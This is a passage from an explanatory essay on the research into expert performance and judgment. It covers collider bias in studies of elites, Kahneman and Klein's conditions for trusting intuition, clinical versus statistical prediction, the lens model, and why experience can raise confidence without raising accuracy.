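Hambrick and colleagues accept that restriction of range lowers the figure for elite performers, but they point out that Ericsson and colleagues claimed in 1993 that practice was closely related to performance even in this group. The 1% figure doesn't support that claim, though it doesn't show that practice stops working for elite performers either.

A larger and more surprising set of results appeared in *Science* in December 2025. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review by Güllich, Barth, Hambrick and Macnamara, brought together 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who were among the best in the world in sports, chess, classical music, science and other fields.

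The result that drew most attention was that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are nearly 90% different people. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% later did so as adults, and 28% of those who competed internationally as adults had done so as juniors. For every 100 international juniors, then, there are about 64 international adults, and 18 people are in both groups. Those 18 are about 12% of the 146 people in total. Even so, early success was a very strong predictor, since the odds of reaching the international adult level were 49 times higher for international juniors than for other young athletes in their sport. Most adult stars came from those other athletes only because they made up more than 99% of young athletes.

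Güllich and colleagues then compared the very best adults with those just below them and found the usual relationships reversed. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes and other sports more, typically two of them over nine years of childhood and adolescence. They had also improved more slowly at first. In chess, 15 players who ranked in the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 had been weaker at age 14, on average, than nine who ranked fourth to tenth.

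The evidence on scientists follows the same pattern. In one dataset, 330 future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics or chemistry had less citation impact early in their careers than 1,595 people who were nominated but never won. In another, 45 German laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students, and took longer to become full professors, than 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. Laureates had also studied or worked in more fields, inside and outside science. The pooled effect size for this breadth was d = 0.58, so if the scores were bell-shaped, the average laureate had a broader background than about 72% of the comparison group. A study of 20,040 scientists found that they tended to produce bursts of high-impact work after several years of exploring other subjects.

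These comparisons come closer to research taste than anything in the 2014 meta-analysis, but "practice" has a much looser meaning in them, covering jobs, degrees and hobbies such as music. None of the datasets recorded how long anyone had practised choosing research problems. A Nobel Prize is also an imperfect measure of judgment, because a committee awards it, often for a single discovery that may have been partly luck.

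Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses for future research to explain the advantage of breadth. People who try several fields may be more likely to find one that suits them, may become more flexible learners, or may be less likely to burn out or get stuck in a field they no longer enjoy. Critics of the research doubt that the advantage exists.

### Could selection produce the reversal?

The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, but that looking only at elites reverses the relationship. Statisticians call this collider bias. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised the same concern, noting that short players in the NBA seem to do pretty well. Height is an enormous advantage in basketball, but a short man gets into the league only if he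 is exceptional in other ways. A study of NBA players alone could therefore find that height hardly matters.

A small invented example shows how the sign can change. Six scientists have the following scores for early and adult performance:

| Scientist | Early | Adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

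Across all six scientists, the correlation between early and adult scores is 0.54, so early performance is a good sign. If a study includes only people whose two scores add up to at least 10, scientists 4, 5 and 6 remain, and the correlation among them is −1, even though nothing about how scientists develop has changed.

Güllich and colleagues had anticipated two other statistical objections, restriction of range and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones). They argued that neither explains why a relationship would turn negative. That is a reasonable answer to those objections but not to Nivard's, because collider bias can turn a positive relationship negative.

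Nivard's objection assumes that early success affects selection directly, as the early score does in the example. If a study selected people by their adult performance alone, it would not exclude anyone at a given adult level because of her early performance, so the comparison between world-class and national-class adults would still be valid. The reversal requires early success to help people into the comparison group even when their adult performance would not have earned them a place. This might happen if a national team keeps a former junior star on past form, or if scientists nominate a colleague for a Nobel Prize because of a famous early paper. Both are plausible, but the size of the bias depends on how often they happen.

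*Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes a broader case, using simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's apparent effect, and can make two helpful factors appear to trade off against each other. The results depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined "elite." This makes the reversals in the *Science* review a weak basis for advice, though it doesn't prove that selection caused all of them. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, still recommends that children try several sports, but warns that a negative correlation among elites does not show that early success or specialization holds anyone back.

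The same caution applies to a young scientist who reads that Nobel laureates had broad interests and wonders whether to spend less time on her own field. The comparison groups were Nobel nominees and winners of major national awards. They did not include people who had divided their time among three fields and achieved little in any of them, so she can't learn from the data how often that happens.

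## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

Hours of practice only roughly predict how well someone performs, so people who rely on an expert need another way to decide whether to trust her. That decision is hardest when she uses intuition, a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning about the cues behind it. A cue is an observable feature of a situation that may help predict its outcome, such as the colour of smoke or a patient's temperature. If the expert can't name the cues she used, others can't check her reasons.

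For decades, two groups of psychologists gave opposite impressions of expert intuition. Those who studied chess masters and firefighters admired it, while those who compared clinicians with simple formulas found that the formulas usually did at least as well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had spent much of his studying the successes of experts, set out to map their disagreements. They found that they agreed on most of the important questions.

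### Fire commanders who never made a decision

De Groot's chess masters saw good moves almost at once. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this as a perceptual skill, estimating that a master can immediately recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. Strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn that many.

Klein found something similar among firefighters. In 1984 the US Army Research Institute asked for proposals to study how people make life-and-death decisions under time pressure. Klein (2011) recalls in *Insight* that, according to existing research, nobody should have been able to make a good decision in less than half an hour, yet fire commanders did it in seconds. The first commander he interviewed could not remember ever making a decision. He said he just followed procedures, but Klein asked to see them and learned that nobody had written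 them down.

Another commander had sent his crew through a house to reach a kitchen fire at the back. Klein asked why they hadn't stayed outside and sprayed water through a rear window. The commander hadn't noticed that he was choosing between two methods of attack, but he explained that spraying from outside would have pushed the fire further into the house.

Klein's team had expected commanders to compare two options, but they usually considered only one. The team called this strategy recognition-primed decision making:

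1. The commander recognizes the situation as a familiar type, so he knows which cues to watch, what should happen next, which goals make sense and what to do.
2. He imagines carrying out the first plan that comes to mind, to see whether it would work in this particular case. Klein calls this mental simulation.
3. If the plan seems to work, he acts on it. If he sees a flaw, he tries to fix it, and if he can't easily do so, he simulates the next most plausible plan.
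4. If events surprise him, he reconsiders whether he has understood the situation.

One rescue shows both the strategy and its limits. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and landed on the struts of a road sign, where she lay face down and barely conscious. The commander thought of fitting the usual rescue harness from the front, but lifting her into position would have endangered his crew. He imagined fitting it from behind, but pictured her back bending dangerously. After rejecting a few more ideas, he thought of the belt that firefighters use to secure themselves to a ladder, and found no problem with it. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slid out of it as the crew lifted her. Another crew happened to be raising a ladder from the road below and caught her.

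Researchers have since found the same strategy in military command and the management of offshore oil installations, among other fields. But interviews about memorable cases can't show how often commanders are right. Researchers in Klein's tradition, known as naturalistic decision making, usually rely on colleagues to identify the experts, and Burgman and colleagues found that such ratings had little to do with accuracy. Firefighters, though, have better evidence about one another than the participants in Burgman's workshops had, because they can see how far a fire spread.

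### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63 of the studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Clinicians did at least as well as the formulas in more than half of the studies, though a formula that only matches them is usually much cheaper. *The Meta-Analysis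 of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found a modest advantage for statistical methods.

The formula can be simple. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes one for graduate admissions that added up students' test scores, grades and a measure of selectivity, with equal weight on each. The total correlated at 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, while the admissions committee's judgments correlated at 0.19. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the committee, because faculty could rate only the students it had admitted. Selecting students on a measure restricts its range, which tends to lower its correlation with later ratings.

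Scientists make similar errors about their own work. In Kahneman's first experiment with Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, said how many participants they would want in various studies. They relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew how to calculate the answer.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had reached different conclusions because they had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive psychologists had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the thing being judged does not change. Kahneman and Klein give his lists of occupations:

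| Performance of experienced professionals | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
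| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau proposed that experts do well when outcomes are predictable and they have a lot of experience and good feedback. This fits the lists, but he was looking for features that separated occupations whose results he already knew, so the lists can't independently test his explanation. Each occupation also covers many different tasks, and a physicist may be excellent at solving physics problems but poor at predicting which ones will matter.

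The two groups also held experts to different standards. Klein's tradition compares a professional with the best people in the same field, while Kahneman's compares her with the best possible use of the available information. An experienced clinician can do much better than a novice but still do worse than a formula.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's account of skilled intuition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. In Simon's words, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A nurse senses that a baby is ill much as anyone notices that a friend looks tired.

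If intuition is recognition, it can be trusted only if the available cues predict the outcome reliably enough, which psychologists call environmental validity. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, but public information about a company probably can't predict its share price, because traders would already have acted on it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category as share prices.

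A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the cards and the betting contain enough information for skill to show over time.

People also need enough opportunity to learn the cues, which means long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Children learn to tell dogs from cats after relatively few examples, while chess masters need thousands of hours. A firefighter who has fought hundreds of house fires may have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when an unexpected impact has stripped the heat shielding from its steel.

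People who have not learned the cues often have an intuition anyway. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to guess the college grade average of Julie, who could read fluently at age four. Most people immediately think of a grade average about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question, how impressive her reading was, without noticing. Early reading predicts college grades only weakly, so the best guess is much closer to the average student's grades.

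This is why confidence is a poor guide. The guess about Julie comes to mind as effortlessly as a chess master's move, so people can't tell from the experience which is skilled and which is a mistake. Confidence depends heavily on whether the evidence forms a coherent story, even if the evidence is flimsy. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend ignoring how sure the expert feels and asking whether the environment is predictable and whether she has had a chance to learn it.

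They recommend asking this about each task, since most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill in some of their tasks and little or none in others. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst's case is especially risky because both tasks draw on the same knowledge, and success at one can make her and her clients too confident about the other.

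### Kind and wicked environments

In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if people get accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in judgments that are quite inaccurate.

His most striking example, taken from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands in between. Many of those he picked out did fall ill, because he had infected them. He had long experience and clear feedback, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill. Even rapid, clear feedback can mislead if making the judgment changes the outcome.

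A person's judgment often determines which outcomes they get to see. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Similarly, a researcher who chooses one project over another rarely finds out how the other would have gone.

### The lens model

The lens model separates the limits that the environment places on a judge's accuracy from the judge's own failings. It gets its name because the judge can't see the outcome directly and has to infer it from a set of cues, which act as the lens. Suppose a research manager rates 200 proposals using only the clarity of the question, the applicant's record and the result of a pilot experiment. Years later, someone measures how useful each project was.

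One statistical formula gives each cue the weight that best predicts the projects' usefulness. Another gives each cue the weight that best reproduces the manager's own ratings, so it serves as a model of her judgment. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the equation that connects the two:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the manager's ratings and the projects' actual usefulness.
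- **Re** is environmental predictability, the correlation between the best formula's predictions and the actual usefulness.
- **Rs** is consistency, the correlation between the manager's ratings and the predictions of the formula that models her.
- **G** is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- **C** is the unmodelled component, the correlation between what the two formulas fail to explain. It is positive if she knows something useful that a weighted sum of the cues misses, such as that a good pilot result matters only when the question is clear.

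If Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is zero, the manager's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. If she applied the same weights with perfect consistency, Rs would be 1 and her accuracy would rise to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Her ratings would then account for 29% of the variance in usefulness instead of 14%, even though she had learned nothing new about research. If the cues barely predicted usefulness, with an Re of 0.1, perfect consistency would raise her accuracy only from 0.06 to 0.09.

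The model of the manager is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is also 0.54. This leads to the odd prediction that a formula that only imitates a judge can outperform her, because it applies her policy without her inconsistency. The manager could beat her own model only if knowledge missing from the model made up for her inconsistency, which in this example would require a C above 0.28.

Goldberg tested the prediction on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist that predicted their ratings from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions at 0.31. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it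 imitated in 25 of 29 cases (86%). When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

The improvement was consistent but small, and it did not appear everywhere. At one of the seven hospitals and clinics the patients came from, the typical psychologist clearly did better than the model, 0.20 against 0.13. The psychologists also never met the patients, and a clinician who talked to them might notice things the test scores missed, which would raise C. In Meehl's review, though, clinicians often had such extra information and still did worse.

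The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, which was better than modelling a typical psychologist. A model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. In terms of the lens model, averaging had already cancelled out some individual errors, raising Rs from 0.77 to 0.89, so a model had less inconsistency to remove. The model also discarded some valid knowledge, since C was 0.13 for the average and 0.08 for the typical individual.

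These methods are attractive where outcomes are rarely known, because modelling a judge or averaging several requires no record of who was right. But they can only remove noise, so if all the judges share a mistaken belief about what makes a project useful, the model will reproduce that mistake every time.

Kahneman and Klein point out that these studies have not shown clinicians missing strong, obvious cues that a formula detected. Most of the tasks had low validity, and formulas did better largely because they can detect weak cues and use them consistently. Formulas also do better when validity is very high, because people's attention occasionally lapses. But building a good formula requires a suitable list of cues, many similar cases, a measurable outcome and reasonably stable conditions.

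### Can anyone know the validity in advance?

Kahneman and Klein's advice is useful only if someone can tell how valid an environment is before deciding whether to trust the expert. They admit this can be difficult. Their main evidence that long-term political events are unpredictable is that experts consistently failed to predict them better than untrained newspaper readers. The argument is circular if we infer low validity from an expert's failure and then use low validity to explain that failure.

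Experts can also fail in a predictable environment. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to develop good judgment but overlooked important statistics and paid too much attention to how players looked. This is a problem for their claim that talented people with valid cues and good feedback will eventually develop skill. They could reply that the scouts' feedback was worse than it seemed, perhaps because scouts rarely saw how the players they rejected turned out. That may be true, but if every failure can be explained by a hidden flaw in the feedback, the claim becomes very hard to test.

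Researchers can assess validity without looking at experts' results. If records of past cases exist, a statistician can estimate Re directly, though a low estimate may only mean that nobody measured the right cues. A causal theory can also help. For example, there are good medical reasons to expect an infection to cause early signs, and good economic reasons to expect a share price to reflect public information. Validity is much harder to assess in a field with neither outcome records nor a well-tested theory. Experts in such a field may have excellent intuition, but outsiders would have little reason to trust it.

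Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* argues that a field can be ill-structured without being wicked. A field is ill-structured if the same concept looks very different from case to case, as "competitive advantage" does in business. Whether the environment is wicked depends on the feedback a person gets, which she can sometimes change. Commoncog cites Hogarth's example of emergency-room doctors, who treat conditions with real, learnable symptoms but rarely find out what happened to their patients. A hospital could make their environment kinder by sending them the results.

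The distinction is sound, but Commoncog takes it too far in suggesting that people can build a kinder learning environment in any field. For example, it recommends that investors keep a journal of their decisions but offers no evidence that investors who keep one pick better stocks. Better records can help a person learn cues that predict the outcome. If no such cues are available, an accurate journal can still usefully show her that she has no skill, but it can't do more than that.

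### Where Kahneman and Klein still differ

In his introduction to Klein's 2011 account, Kahneman wrote that Klein was "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition" and disliked the word "bias." Their remaining disagreements are mostly about situations between chess, where cues are excellent, and the stock market, where they are useless.

In an interview with McKinsey, Klein said that major business decisions such as acquisitions and research investments do not take place in high-validity environments, but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence. He would trust a surgeon who had done the same operation many times, but was less willing than Klein to trust anyone's intuition about a problem that was unique or nearly unique.

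They also disagreed about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks such as preparing an aircraft for takeoff, but thinks that ambiguous situations call for expertise to judge whether an item applies. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most when validity is low. A checklist may stop someone from becoming overconfident, for instance by making her ask whether several reports came from one source, though it won't make an uncertain situation predictable.

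Kahneman and Klein would give somewhat different advice to the researcher choosing between projects A and B. Kahneman would advise her to put off an overall judgment until she had collected and checked the relevant information, since an early impression could distort how she read the rest. Klein would advise her to take her first preference seriously as one piece of evidence and then imagine how each project might unfold, because strict procedures for avoiding errors can also suppress insights.

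Kahneman and Klein both recommend Klein's "premortem," in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. They cite research showing that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. Kahneman guesses that a premortem will usually improve a plan without causing anyone to abandon it, so it may help more with designing project A or B than with choosing between them.

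## Why can experience raise confidence without raising accuracy?

Kahneman and Klein advise people to disregard how sure an expert feels, because confidence can grow without accuracy improving. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an experiment in which this happened within a single case.

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes his design. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates read a four-part case about Joseph Kidd, a 29-year-old war veteran with a history of "adolescent maladjustment." The first part briefly introduced Kidd, and the others covered his childhood, his school and college years, and his army service and later life. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would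 get 20% right.

| After reading | Correct answers | Average confidence | Answers changed since last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 26% | 33% | |
| Part 2 | 23% | 39% | 13.2 |
| Part 3 | 28% | 46% | 11.4 |
| Part 4 | 28% | 53% | 8.1 |

Confidence rose by 20 percentage points and accuracy by only two. The psychologists did not do significantly better than the students, though with eight psychologists and six undergraduates, Oskamp could have detected only a large difference.

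The last column suggests that the readers became less willing to revise their picture of Kidd as each new part added to it. This would fit Kahneman and Klein's argument that confidence follows the coherence of a story. Hogarth adds that people are especially confident when the cues are redundant, because a repeated pattern rarely suggests a second interpretation. Five references praising a job applicant feel like strong evidence, but if the referees all heard the same story from the same colleague, the five are little better than one.

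Oskamp used only one case, and the questions may have been nearly unanswerable from the information he gave, so reading more may not have helped anyone. He also varied how much people knew about the patient, not how many years they had worked. Two earlier studies, one of them his own, had found experienced psychologists less confident in their diagnoses than inexperienced ones. His result explains how a person can become too sure of a particular judgment, but it doesn't show whether a whole career has the same effect.

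### Experience and clinical judgment

A second paper from *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, by Spengler and colleagues (2009), pooled 75 studies of judgments such as diagnoses and prognoses by 4,607 clinicians. More experienced clinicians were slightly more accurate (d = 0.12). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average experienced clinician would do better than about 55% of the less experienced ones. An update with research from 1997 to 2010 found nearly the same effect (d = 0.16).

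Spengler and colleagues found that experience had only a small effect on clinicians' accuracy. The effect size of 0.12 converts to a correlation of 0.06, so experience explains less than half a percent of the variance. A conventional way to illustrate that correlation is to imagine that 53 of 100 experienced clinicians judge correctly, compared with 47 of 100 inexperienced ones. The difference is six percentage points, but Spengler and colleagues describe it as almost a 13% increase in accuracy, because 53 is about 13% more than 47, and this makes the effect sound larger than it is.

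Most of these studies compared people who all had some training, which may hide early gains. One of the largest effects, d = 1.71, came from comparing people with no clinical experience to people with a lot of it. Clinicians may get most of the benefit of experience early on and improve very little after that.

More confident clinicians do tend to be slightly more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. If both follow bell curves, the more confident of two clinicians would be the more accurate about 55% of the time. Miller and colleagues conclude that clinicians' confidence is better calibrated than scholars had assumed. But a correlation can't show that clinicians are right as often as they expect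 to be, since those who always overestimated their chance of being right by 20 percentage points could still be most confident when they were most often right.

### Therapists followed over time

Comparisons between junior and senior clinicians can mislead because the two groups differ in more than experience. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) instead followed the same therapists over time. (This is Simon Goldberg, not the Goldberg who modelled psychologists' ratings in 1970.) The study used 18 years of records from the counselling centre of a large US university, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Before each session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily functioning.

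The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations during therapy, about as much as patients in clinical trials. But this gain shrank by 0.012 for every year of a therapist's experience (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021). According to the paper, each extra year would mean one fewer successful outcome among 148 patients. The decline is tiny, but the therapists as a group clearly did not improve with experience.

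Goldberg and colleagues also report that 67 of the 170 therapists (39%) had an upward trend, but that probably overstates how many actually improved. Half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, so luck alone would have produced many upward trends. Their main statistical model allows for this and estimates that therapists' true yearly changes averaged −0.012, with a standard deviation of about 0.017. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 24% of therapists were improving.

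A common objection to such findings is that senior staff get the harder cases. Suppose a senior therapist takes 80 hard cases and 20 easy ones, and succeeds with 60% of the hard cases and 95% of the easy ones. A junior colleague takes 20 hard cases and 80 easy ones, and succeeds with 50% and 90%. The senior therapist is better at both kinds, but she succeeds in 67 of her 100 cases and her colleague succeeds in 82.

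The objection is weaker at this centre because it assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot. The decline also remained when the researchers controlled for patients' initial distress, the length of treatment and the size of each therapist's caseload. A more serious limitation is that half the therapists had less than 2.6 years of data, so the study provides little evidence about what happens over a full career.

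Experience did help in one respect, as the odds that a patient would leave after only one or two sessions fell by about 2% with each year. (*Correction to Goldberg et al. (2016)* (2023) fixed a sentence that had described the coding of this measure backwards.) Germer and colleagues (2022) repeated the study and largely found no association between experience and outcomes. Their result makes the decline in outcomes less certain but supports the conclusion that therapists don't generally improve.

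However, Goldberg and colleagues cite a 20-year survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt that they were developing professionally. Those with at least 15 years in practice were more likely than less experienced therapists to feel effective. The survey and the outcome study covered different therapists, and some of those surveyed may have been right about themselves.

The therapists at the counselling centre could see their patients' scores at any time, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain why they didn't improve. But they could only learn from the scores whether a patient was getting better, not what to do differently. Differences between therapists explained only about 1% of the variance in how much patients improved, so an individual patient's progress was very weak evidence about a therapist's methods. About half the patients improved by more than measurement error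 would explain, so almost every therapist regularly saw successes. Training that gives therapists something more specific to work on may help more.

### Doctors' years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, looked for every study that related doctors' performance to their age or years in practice, and found 62 evaluations. In 45 of them, older or more experienced doctors did worse on at least some measures and no better on the rest.

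| What the researchers measured | Evaluations | Worse with more years on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health and other outcomes | 7 | 4 |

Only two evaluations found that performance rose steadily with experience, and one of them found this on only some of its measures. Two others found that performance rose at first and then fell. In one of those, doctors with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care.

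The evidence is strongest for doctors' knowledge and weakest for patient outcomes. The best outcome study covered 39,007 patients hospitalized for heart attacks. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor's graduation, but the standard error was 0.27%, so even this estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. Choudhry and colleagues also counted results instead of pooling them, which shows how often researchers found a decline but not how large it was.

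Much of the decline may be in knowledge rather than judgment. In a survey about heart attacks, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in ones that trials had discredited, such as giving the drug lidocaine as a precaution. An older doctor who had learned to give lidocaine would have seen most of her patients survive, as most would have without it, so her own experience would have given her no reason to stop.

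The comparisons also mix experience with generation. In 2000, a doctor who graduated in 1970 had 25 more years of practice than one who graduated in 1995, but had also trained before evidence-based medicine became standard. Choudhry and colleagues accept that the gap may shrink as the younger generation ages. They add that experienced doctors may have better judgment in complex cases, though nobody had rigorously tested this. Their review is therefore good evidence that years in practice don't keep a doctor up to date, but much weaker evidence that a doctor's judgment gets worse.

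### The applicants a recruiter never sees

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth explained in 1978 how people can keep trusting a judgment that has no value if they see outcomes only for the options they chose. A bank, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

Suppose a recruiter hires 20 of 100 applicants, 70 of whom would do the job well. She has no skill at judging applicants, so her choices are no better than random.

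| | Would succeed | Would fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Rejected | 56 | 24 | 70% |

The recruiter sees only the first row. Fourteen of her 20 choices worked out, so she may well conclude that she has a good eye for talent. She would need the second row to discover that she doesn't, but she can't see how the people in it perform because they work elsewhere.

She could even be worse than chance without noticing. If she were drawn to slightly weaker candidates and hired 12 who succeeded and eight who failed, she would still see more successes than failures, even though 58 of the 80 she rejected, or 72.5%, would have succeeded. If only 30 of the 100 could do the job, hiring at random would give her about six successes and 14 failures, and she would probably start to doubt herself. Her skill would be the same as in the first case, but her confidence would be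 lower because the job was harder.

Even a better record wouldn't prove that a recruiter has skill. If every applicant has a 70% chance of success, a recruiter with no skill will get 16 or more successes out of 20 about one time in four.

Larrick and Feiler describe a related problem in which people see every outcome but not always its full size. A shop manager who orders 100 coats and sells 80 knows that demand was 80. If she sells all 100, she can't tell whether 101 or 200 people wanted one. If she orders 100 every season and demand over four seasons is 80, 100, 120 and 140, her sales average 95 while demand averages 110. In experiments, people underestimated demand even when they understood the basic principles of stock management and were paid for accuracy. Doctors have a similar difficulty, because the patients who come back for more care are not typical of all those they treated.

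### Judgments that change the outcome

Hogarth's example of a doctor who spread typhoid as he "diagnosed" it was extreme, but milder versions are common. Someone who smiles at an acquaintance and gets a smile back may take it as a sign that the acquaintance likes her, even though the acquaintance might not have smiled if she hadn't smiled first.

The recruiter can do the same thing to her hires. Suppose the company gives all 20 of them a mentor and good training, which raises their chance of success from 70% to 85%, so about 17 should succeed. If she learned that only 70% of the rejected applicants had succeeded in similar jobs elsewhere, the comparison would seem to prove her skill, even though the mentoring and training produced the whole difference. Following up the rejected applicants would fill in the missing row, but to separate her skill from the effect of the support, she would have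 to give some of them the same job, mentoring and training.

A researcher is in the same position when she picks project B over project A and then gives B her best ideas and most of her time. If B succeeds, she can't easily tell whether that's because she chose well or because she worked hard.

Acting on a good judgment can also make it look wrong. A doctor may correctly predict that a patient will develop an infection without treatment. If she gives a drug that prevents it, the infection she predicted never appears.

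### Remembering the forecast after the result

People also learn too little from outcomes because they misremember what they expected, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various possible results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

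Misremembering forecasts can make a person's record look much better than it was. Suppose a researcher privately gives each of ten projects a 50% chance of success, and five succeed. She could not tell which would succeed, and her average squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. A year later, she remembers having given 70% to the successes and 30% to the failures. That would reduce her error to 0.3² = 0.09 and suggest that she could partly tell them apart in advance. Because the outcomes no longer seem surprising, she sees nothing to correct. Written forecasts would prevent this mistake, but she still wouldn't know how projects that nobody tried would have turned out.

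### Rain and pneumonia

Weather forecasters largely avoid these problems. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain. Over years of forecasting, a forecaster learns within a day whether each prediction was right, judged against a fixed definition of rain. She gets this feedback whatever she predicts, and her prediction doesn't affect whether it rains.

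In 1981 Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead reported a very different result for doctors. The doctors estimated the chance that clinic patients with a cough had pneumonia, and the researchers compared the estimates with chest X-rays. When the doctors put the chance at nearly 90%, only about one patient in five had pneumonia. In ordinary practice, a doctor may treat a patient for pneumonia and see him recover without ever learning whether he had it, so each recovery can look like a correct diagnosis.

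The contrast is consistent with the idea that regular scoring produces good calibration, but doesn't prove it, because other differences could also explain the contrast. Forecasters also have computer models and long statistical records. Doctors may deliberately lean towards diagnosing pneumonia because missing a case is dangerous. Pneumonia is also much rarer among people with coughs than rain is in most places, which makes high probabilities hard to justify. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a warning sign appears in 80% of them and in 10% of everyone else. The sign will appear in 24 patients with pneumonia and 97 without it, so only about 20% of patients with the sign have pneumonia. A doctor who thought only of how often pneumonia causes the sign might put the probability near 80%.

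Larrick and Feiler report that experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses, like weather forecasters, are close to perfectly calibrated, and both get quick, clear results. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that a lot of practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that life rarely provides it.

### When experience does improve accuracy

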